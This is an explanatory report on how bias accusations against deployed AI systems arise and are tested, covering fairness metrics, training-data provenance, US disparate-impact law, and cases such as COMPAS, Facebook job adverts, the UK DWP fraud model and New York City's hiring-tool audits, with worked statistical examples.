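# Bias accusations against deployed AI systems: how they arise, and how training-data and design records are used to test them

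## What a bias accusation claims and what evidence it needs

A bias accusation against an AI system is a complaint that a system already in use treats one group of people worse than another. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability. The law restricts unequal treatment based on these attributes. The accused systems rank job applicants, score borrowers, flag welfare claims, direct police patrols, choose who sees an advertisement or answer questions in a chat window. Often one organisation, the developer, builds the system and another, the deployer, uses it on people.

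One of the best-known accusations concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same for both groups, since about the same share of high-scoring defendants in each reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed from the court data that both sets of figures were right, but the two sides meant different things by "biased".

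### The four claims

An accusation may contain up to four claims:

1. Outcomes differ between groups.
2. The AI system produces the difference.
3. A particular choice of data or design causes the system to produce it.
4. Someone is answerable for it.

To show that outcomes differ, an accuser needs to know how many people from each group went through the process and what happened to them. In this report, a disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever its cause. Suppose an employer rejects 80% of applicants over forty and 60% of younger ones. The screening software may have ranked the older applicants lower. But recruiters may also have passed over older applicants whom the software ranked well, or the older applicants may have applied for more competitive jobs.

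Blaming the software therefore requires evidence about the software itself, such as logs of its scores from before any recruiter acts. An investigator can also run a paired test, sending the system inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name on a CV, and comparing the outputs. A paired test that finds no difference does not rule out bias, because the outputs may depend on a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it, as a graduation year does for age.

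Even after a convincing test of the software, its developer does not know what to change. Tracing the difference to a data or design choice requires records of how the developer built the system and, usually, an experiment on it. Whether anyone is answerable is a separate question that depends on the law and on who made which decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an ongoing US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, the defendant is the developer, not the employers who rejected the applicants.

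### Four measures of disparity

Write $A$ for a person's group, $\hat{Y}=1$ for a positive decision by the system and $Y=1$ for the outcome that the system tries to predict. Most disputes over numbers turn on four measures, which Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, and Chouldechova define in much the same way:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning in a hiring system |
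|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$ | The system selects the same share of each group |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$ | Of the people who would do the job well, it selects the same share of each group |
| Equal false-positive rates | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$ | Of the people who would do it badly, it selects the same share of each group |
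| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A)$ is the same for $A=a$ and $A=b$ | Of the people it selects, the same share of each group does the job well |

Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person being assessed depends on what a positive decision means. In COMPAS, a false positive labels someone who will not reoffend as likely to do so, whereas in hiring it gives the applicant a job.

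The measures also need different records. Statistical parity needs only the decisions, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that it is widely used, in practice and in legal frameworks, where true outcomes are unavailable. Predictive parity needs outcomes only for the people selected. Equal opportunity and equal false-positive rates need outcomes for everyone, but an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Although statistical parity needs less data, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that it is easy to game. An employer could satisfy it by picking the best-qualified men and the same proportion of women at random.

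No system can in general satisfy all four. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members for whom $Y=1$. The share of the group that the system selects is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1) = p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR,$$

where $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If both rates are equal across groups but $p$ is not, the selection rates must differ, unless the system is no better than a coin toss. Predictive parity runs into a similar conflict. Write $PPV$ for the share of positive decisions that prove correct and $FNR$ for the share of true positives that the system misses. True positives make up $p(1-FNR)$ of the group and false positives $(1-p)FPR$. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

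$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

In the COMPAS data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a tool has a $PPV$ of 65% and an $FNR$ of 35% in both groups. The identity then fixes its false-positive rate at 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. While the base rates differ and prediction stays imperfect, a designer can remove that gap only by making the $PPV$ or $FNR$ unequal. So an accuser who reports unequal false-positive rates and a developer who reports predictive parity can both be right, but neither has shown why the base rates differ. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because reoffending is recorded as a new arrest and police do not watch all neighbourhoods equally.

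### Where a disparity can enter a decision system

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data", the usual explanation for a disparity, covers too many different faults to help anyone fix one. Their framework follows a system, such as a tool that scores job applicants, from data collection to use.

The developer starts by collecting records of past applicants. If few of them are women, the model learns less about women and makes more mistakes about them. A representative sample doesn't always help, since a group that makes up 5% of the population makes up 5% of the sample too. Even complete and accurate records come from a world in which some groups had worse chances.

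Bias can also come from the labels, which are the answers that the model learns to predict. Databases don't directly record who is a good employee, so the developer uses a substitute, such as managers' ratings. The substitute causes bias when it works differently for different groups. If managers watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will record more errors for that group. Pradhan and colleagues describe a case in the Adult dataset, which researchers often use to predict who earns over $50,000. The dataset records household income, so married men look like high earners.

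Choices made in training can also introduce bias. One is to use a single model for everyone, even though an input can mean different things in different groups. For example, HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways across ethnicities and sexes. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises a later version of the framework, which adds "learning bias", meaning modelling choices that widen gaps in performance. Testing can miss these problems if the test set underrepresents the same groups as the training set. In two common benchmarks for face analysis, only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images showed dark-skinned women, so a product could fail on this group and still score well.

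After training, someone adjusts the scores and picks a cut-off. These choices can change the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) even when the model stays the same. If 40% of men and 30% of women score above 70, while 10% of men and 5% of women score above 90, raising the cut-off from 70 to 90 lowers the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.5.

Once the system is in use, a recruiter may trust its low scores for some applicants and overrule them for others. A court may use a tool that predicts reoffending to help set the length of a sentence, which is a different task. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, also includes in this stage a tool's drift from assisting a person to acting alone. The resulting decisions become the records for the next model.

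Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary engineers to show why it matters where bias enters a system. One finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often, collects more pictures of women, and sees the detector improve. The other has a model that rates women as less suitable for jobs, collects more records of women, and sees no change. The smile detector had too few examples of women, while the hiring model was trained on skewed human ratings, and the new records carried the same skew. In the framework's notation, a function $s$ samples people from the population and a function $t$ turns their true outcomes into recorded labels. Collecting more data changes $s$ but not $t$. Both engineers started with similar-looking disparities, so the size of a gap cannot show where it came from.

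### Language models

A chatbot has more stages. The developer first pre-trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and often adds a "mid-training" phase on selected data. Post-training then turns the general model into an assistant, using example answers, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning. The deployer may add hidden instructions and filters. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix It in Post"*, warn that each stage of training could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, and that no studies quantitatively link data to bias across the whole sequence. Changes made after training can also affect bias in the output. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company changed the pictures without changing the model, by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

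Evidence is mixed on which stage of training matters most. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured stereotyping in over 780 checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. In one small model, OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose mostly within the first 7% of pre-training, then stayed roughly level through the rest of training, including post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement rather than differences between groups.

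Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the 7B version of OLMo 3, a fully open model, write short stories about workers from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. Post-training greatly raised the odds that a story was about a woman. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers and 3.14 times as high after the final stage, but carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male.

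The difference probably comes from what each team measured. Yahia and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities a model gives to two prewritten sentences, while Gadhia and colleagues looked at what the model writes. Complaints about chatbots are nearly always about what they write, so blaming the pre-training data is too hasty. None of these models has more than 13 billion parameters, and commercial assistants may behave differently.

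### Record, association and cause

Provenance evidence is the record of where a system's data came from and how its makers chose and changed the data, labels, model versions and settings. People on both sides of a dispute expect these records to prove more than they can. A record of the data, a statistical association between the data and the system's behaviour, and proof that the data caused the behaviour are three separate things.

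Few outsiders will ever have a training record as complete as OLMo 3's, yet it did not explain the model's behaviour. The developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the roughly 2.1 million examples behind the first stage of post-training, so Gadhia and colleagues could count the references to women and men. Female words such as "she" appeared 7.7% more often than male ones, which might suggest more stories about women. Mentions of the 15 occupations in the study were mostly male, which suggests fewer. Neither count explains why the odds more than doubled.

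An association goes further by linking the data to the behaviour statistically. Yahia and colleagues measured how much more often the words of a stereotype appear together in the training text than chance would predict, and checked whether models favoured stereotypes whose words were more strongly paired. Both model families did so from about the 2,000th training step onwards, after the team controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This is consistent with models learning stereotypes as they learn language, but the word pairs may also merely accompany some other feature of the text from which models learn the stereotype.

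To prove that training data caused a bias, investigators need to change the data, keep everything else fixed, and measure the bias again. A removal test does this by retraining the model without a chosen part of its data. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models whose makers had varied only the data recipe. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. One blend of two text collections also produced a higher stereotyping score than either collection alone. Models trained on the separate collections scored 60.97% and 61.92%, while a blend with three parts of the second to one of the first scored 63.49%.

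That last figure calls for caution, because a gap of 1.6 points between two single runs could easily be luck. The team also compared ten smaller models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Their scores on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. On the other benchmark, their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points. An expert who retrains a model once and reports a change therefore hasn't ruled out the seed as the cause.

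### Intent and disparate impact

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination, which require different proof. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people worse because of a protected attribute, as when a manager has a tool configured to rank women lower. Proving it requires evidence of what people intended and did. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens one group more without sufficient justification, whatever anyone intended. A model that learned a pattern from old ratings fits this second theory more easily, because the result can occur without anyone intending it.

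According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the complainant in an employment case must prove, usually with statistics, that a practice has a substantial and significant adverse effect on a protected group. The employer is then liable unless it shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant does not have to identify the dataset or design choice at fault. Provenance evidence matters more to the defence, because an employer who calls a score job-related has to explain what it measures. That may be difficult to defend if the score measures managers' past ratings.

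Federal agencies have lately turned against the theory. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports that on 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, announced that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, though it will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in credit. The FTC objects that the theory presumes unlawful discrimination from a mere difference in outcomes, even though "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently." The FTC is right that such differences are common, which is a good reason not to stop at showing that outcomes differ, but its objection leaves out the employer's chance to justify the practice. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old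 guidelines has also gone to the White House for review.

The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor points out that they remain available even when an agency scales back enforcement. But fewer of the people bringing such claims will have a federal investigator to demand the records for them.

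## How accusations surface after release

A person rejected by an AI system usually learns only their own result. Detecting a disparity requires comparing many results, and the organisation that holds them has little reason to publish the comparison. Accusations therefore tend to come from people who have found another way to compare results.

| Who notices | What they can see | What they usually miss | Typical first evidence |
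|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Their own results | Everyone else's results | A run of rejections, or a comparison with a spouse or colleague |
| Journalists and campaigners | Documents they obtain, and systems they can try out | Systems closed to outsiders | An internal report or a small experiment |
| Academic auditors | Outputs and errors on a test they design | How deployers use the outputs | Error rates by group |
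| Equality bodies and regulators | Records they have the power to demand | Systems that nobody complains about | A complaint with someone else's test attached |
| Auditors whom a law requires | Selection rates for the groups the law names | Other groups, and employers who decide the law doesn't cover them | A table of impact ratios |
| Whistleblowers | Internal tests and arguments | Work outside their own team | A document, or an account given to a reporter |
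| The operator | Every decision, and some later outcomes | Traits it doesn't record | An internal fairness analysis |

### Why affected people rarely see a disparity

Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. An older applicant who applies for ten jobs has an 11% chance of being rejected every time, compared with 3% for a younger one. Ten straight rejections are weak evidence of bias, since they happen to some younger applicants too. An investigator would need results for about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

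Derek Mobley had received more than 100 rejections when he sued Workday, but those rejections cannot show how the software treated other applicants. Complaints about Apple Card spread in 2019 after a husband compared his credit limit with his wife's, a comparison that few customers can make. Someone arrested after a false face-recognition match knows that the software made a mistake, but not whether it makes mistakes more often for people of their race than for others.

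Sometimes people can't tell that an AI system has affected them. A woman who is never shown an advert for a mechanic's job doesn't know that she missed one. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to select requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for fraud checks. According to DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the employee who checks a request doesn't know whether the model selected it. This helps keep employees from assuming fraud, but it also means they can't tell the claimant why the request was checked. Claimants can't tell from the delay either, because a legitimate claimant typically waits one extra day, the same as under DWP's other fraud controls.

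Refusals are also rare, so a claimant who is refused is unlikely to know another who was. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. According to a DWP letter in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff refused around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged over three years.

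### Outside tests and the ruling on Facebook's job adverts

Campaigners and academics can produce their own evidence by testing a deployed system. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness paid for real job adverts on Facebook in the UK and let Facebook's delivery algorithm choose who saw them. Men made up 96% of the audience for a mechanic's job and 75% for a pilot's. Women made up 95% of the audience for a nursery nurse's job and 77% for a psychologist's. The general make-up of Facebook's users can't explain this, because the same advertiser reached almost only men with one advert and almost only women with another. The results don't show why the algorithm did this, but it may have learned from who clicked on similar adverts before.

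Global Witness later ran tests in five more countries. Its figures came from Ad Manager, Facebook's dashboard for advertisers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. Ad Manager breaks an audience down by gender and age but not by race. Anyone with a small budget could therefore find a gender gap in the audience for Facebook adverts, but a racial gap of the same size would have been much harder to detect.

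In 2023 the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes took the results to the human-rights and data-protection authorities in their countries. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports the institute's view that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. The institute found that Meta had failed to show that the algorithm does not discriminate, according to the television station KVIA. The complainants could therefore win by showing a disparity that Meta failed to explain, without examining the algorithm itself.

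France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), ruled on 10 October 2025, four years after the first UK test and more than two years after the complaint. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the body found the system treats users differently because of their gender, which makes it indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The body gave Meta three months to report how it would make job adverts non-discriminatory. Meta said that it disagreed and was "assessing our options", according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

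Meta was free to disagree because the French body's decisions aren't binding. According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), it can still obtain information from public bodies and private companies, which Global Witness could not. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, it can order measures by a deadline and then publish a report naming the organisation. But it mostly acts on problems that others raise. Across all its work in 2025, it handled 165,011 complaints and enquiries and issued 268 decisions, only eight of which opened a case on its own initiative.

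Academic audits have a longer record of leading companies to change their products. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and that of lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the products again. All three companies, which the first study had publicly named, had released new versions, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified the gender of 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

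### The UK's benefit-fraud model

Nobody outside DWP could test its fraud model in this way, because the model scores real requests for money and a researcher who submitted fake ones would risk prosecution. The evidence had to come from documents, which took years to obtain.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, made many freedom-of-information requests, but DWP refused to give details. A National Audit Office report in July 2022 was the first confirmation that DWP was using machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. A parliamentary committee then concluded, partly on the charity's evidence, that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP responded by promising to publish an analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to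 assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The charity complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department's July 2024 annual report still did not include this analysis.

Late in 2024, after repeated requests, the charity obtained an 11-page internal "fairness analysis". Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that it showed statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*, the released papers also showed that DWP had assessed the model several times since at least July 2023 and had found such disparities each time. DWP had therefore detected the problem more than a year before the public learned of it through press coverage of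 the documents the charity obtained.

DWP published an assessment itself in July 2025, covering the year to March 2025. For each group it worked out how often the model referred a request for checking, and how often an employee then refused the payment, which DWP counts as a correct referral. It divided both figures by those of a comparison group:

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
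|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP argues that a higher referral rate is reasonable where the referrals are also more often correct, as they are for the youngest claimants. This argument fails for claimants aged 55 to 65, because the model referred them 2.8 times as often and those referrals were correct less often. Mistaken referrals were therefore more than 2.8 times as common among them. DWP is right to urge caution about the figure for people over 65, which is based on only 0.1% of the requests.

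The nationality figures show the same pattern that was disputed in COMPAS. Referrals of foreign nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, which is predictive parity, but foreign nationals were more than twice as likely to face a mistaken check. A referral counted as correct if an employee agreed with it, which is a weak test of accuracy.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" and kept the model running, though it promised to retrain it to reduce the age and nationality gaps. It pointed out that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random checks, and that a human always makes the decision. An operator can see more than any outsider, but it can't find a disparity in a trait it hasn't recorded, and age was the only protected attribute DWP could test. Fewer than 70% of the flagged claimants had given usable answers to the optional equality questions,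 so DWP published nothing on race or sex. It also warned that a reported illness is not a stand-in for disability.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, has since reviewed classified DWP data and closed its inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that the IMA was assured by this data that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. That makes deliberate use of nationality unlikely, but it does not explain why the model referred foreign nationals 2.27 times as often. A proxy for nationality could produce the same gap, and outsiders can't check the classified data. Meanwhile, DWP is testing another model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

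### Whistleblowers

Employees sometimes reveal bias that the operator found but did not disclose. In 2018 the journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported, citing five people who knew the project, that Amazon had built an experimental CV-rating tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon had realised by 2015 that the tool did not treat men and women alike, but the public learned of this three years later, after the company had dropped the project. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, and outsiders had no records to check this against.

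An insider can explain the reason for a design choice or prove that managers knew about a disparity, which an outside test can't do. But this depends on one person being willing to risk their career. Some countries offer whistleblowers help. In France, the Défenseur des droits advises and protects them, and in 2025 it gave 31 opinions, across all fields, on whether someone qualified as a whistleblower.

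### Compulsory audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with poor results. Readers usually judge the figures by the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

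The city keeps no public register of the audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, though more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The missing audits don't prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), takes its title from this uncertainty.

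Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and none of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. One low ratio is weak evidence of bias, because each audit compares many groups and the figures for small groups vary by chance. A set of high ratios may be even weaker evidence of fairness, because the law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other employers, who may use different cut-offs, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. In 16% of the reports, the auditor used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. Some of these auditors generated the scores with a random-number function, so their results did not measure the tool.

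The biggest gap is in the data on applicants. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some of them, and in several it was missing for most. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selects $s$, and another $x$ applicants have no recorded group. If all of the unknown applicants might belong to this group, its true selection rate $SR$ lies in the range

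$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le SR \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

If a tool selects 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most-selected group has a rate of 50%, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.8. With 50 more applicants whose group is unknown, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, but that is a worst case because the unknown applicants won't all come from one group. When the team assumed instead that they were spread across groups like the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. On either assumption, a rejected applicant can't be sure from a reported ratio of 0.85 that the true ratio is above 0.8.

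The law also leaves out age and disability, and 62% of the audits didn't identify the job. An audit can give an accuser a lead, but it rarely shows how one employer treated applicants for a particular job.

Enforcement has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies mainly on complaints, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites the public to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint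 to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out the required audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Neither review covered employers that had published no audits.

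DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because the department receives very few complaints and rarely looks for violations itself. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and review audits more closely. But it refused to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since ordered its own study of how such tools affect employees.

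### Incident databases and the cases nobody reports

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI in public databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors review cases that the public submits, mostly from news stories. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new incidents there for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, though these include all kinds of harm, not only bias. The rise could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more reporters on the subject. Readers can't separate these causes using the database, because it has no count of unreported decisions. It is useful for finding earlier complaints about a product, but a developer may have few entries only because it attracted little attention.

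In 2023 DWP had its own evidence of disparities in its model, but no public report of them existed for an editor to enter. Gaps in everyday chatbot use are also easy to miss. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits of language models focus on high-stakes decisions such as hiring and child protection, and that laws also target specified uses. Less attention goes to finding harms that nobody has thought to test for. A model that gives some users worse travel plans or study advice may do less damage in each case than a biased hiring tool, but no employer has to publish its impact ratios and no user receives a rejection.

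## Measuring a disparity from outcome records

Someone with a system's decision records can test the first claim in an accusation, that outcomes differ between groups. The calculation is simple, and most disputes come from the choices made before it: which decision to measure, which people to count, which group to compare them with, and which measure to use. The investigator then checks whether chance could explain the gap, and whether it remains after splitting the records by job or employer.

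### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a screening tool decides which job applicants a recruiter will see. It advances 300 of the 1,000 applicants in Group A and 84 of the 400 in Group B.

The outcome to measure is the hiring tool's own decision, because counting only the people hired would mix in the recruiters' choices, which can widen or close a gap. The 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests start with the whole selection process instead. According to the EEOC (2024), if that process has no adverse impact for a job, federal agencies will not usually examine its parts. This enforcement policy doesn't make the parts fair, and a skewed tool could go unnoticed for as long as recruiters made up for it.

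The pool should contain everyone the tool assessed. Leaving out people who withdrew, or including people who lacked a required licence, can create a gap or hide one. Even a complete pool omits people who never applied. Under the guidelines, a small difference may therefore count against an employer who discouraged a group from applying. A large difference may not count if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual mix of candidates.

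US practice is to compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. This works badly when that group is tiny. If four of its five members advance, every other group looks badly treated by comparison. An investigator who names the comparison group before seeing the results avoids both this problem and the suspicion of having picked the most damning comparison.

In the example, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 0.70. The ratio can mislead when nearly everyone passes. A tool that passes 98% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects the second group five times as often. Reporting both rates along with the ratio is safer.

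### The four-fifths rule and tests for chance

The tool's ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, which draws the line at 0.8, but the rule takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test does. Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the two selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ for the selection rate of both groups together. The usual test statistic is

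$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is 384 out of 1,400, or 27.4%, and $z$ is about 3.4. If the tool gave both groups the same chance, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur less than 0.1% of the time. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if $z$ is 1.96 or more, a level that luck alone produces only 5% of the time.

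The rule and the test can disagree in both directions:

| Group A advancing | Group B advancing | Impact ratio | $z$ | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 of 100 | 8 of 40 | 0.67 | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | No | Yes |

The ratio describes the size of a gap, while $z$ also depends on the amount of data. With 140 applicants, even a ratio of 0.67 could easily be luck. With 20,000 applicants, luck can't explain a ratio of 0.90, though people may disagree about whether a gap of that size matters.

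The four-fifths rule is unreliable when used alone on small numbers of applicants. Suppose 100 people from group A and 40 from group B apply, and the tool gives everyone a 30% chance of selection. Group B's selection rate will still fall below four-fifths of group A's more than one time in five. If group B's chance is only 21%, its rate will be at least four-fifths of group A's about one time in three, and the rule will miss the disparity. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that both kinds of mistake are common.

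A significant result can also leave the size of the disparity uncertain. In the first example, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.87, so the accuser can show that the groups had different chances, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a lower ratio may not if the numbers are small and the difference isn't significant. When the numbers are too small, an investigator may use results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Courts choose between the rule and significance tests, and in *Jones v. City of Boston* a federal appeals court rejected the requirement that a gap be practically as well as statistically significant. A developer who designs a tool to keep its ratio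 above 0.8 has not thereby met the legal standard, as *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues. The guidelines don't cover age or disability, so in an age case the ratio can describe a gap, but the rule has no official standing.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion lacks the force of law and employers can still be liable for disparate impact. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule rescinding the guidelines, but its agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Rescission would remove an official threshold, but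 accusers could still calculate the ratio and test whether the disparity could be due to chance.

### Splitting the records by employer

Suppose the 1,400 applicants in the first example applied to two employers that use the same tool. Employer X advances 20% of its applicants and employer Y advances 40%.

| | Group A advancing | Group B advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 100 of 500 (20%) | 76 of 380 (20%) |
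| Employer Y | 200 of 500 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) |

Each employer treats the groups alike, but the pooled impact ratio is still 0.70 and $z$ is still 3.4. The gap arises because 95% of group B applied to the employer that rejects more people, compared with half of group A. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The significance test correctly ruled out luck, but it didn't show whether the gap came from unequal treatment or from where each group applied.

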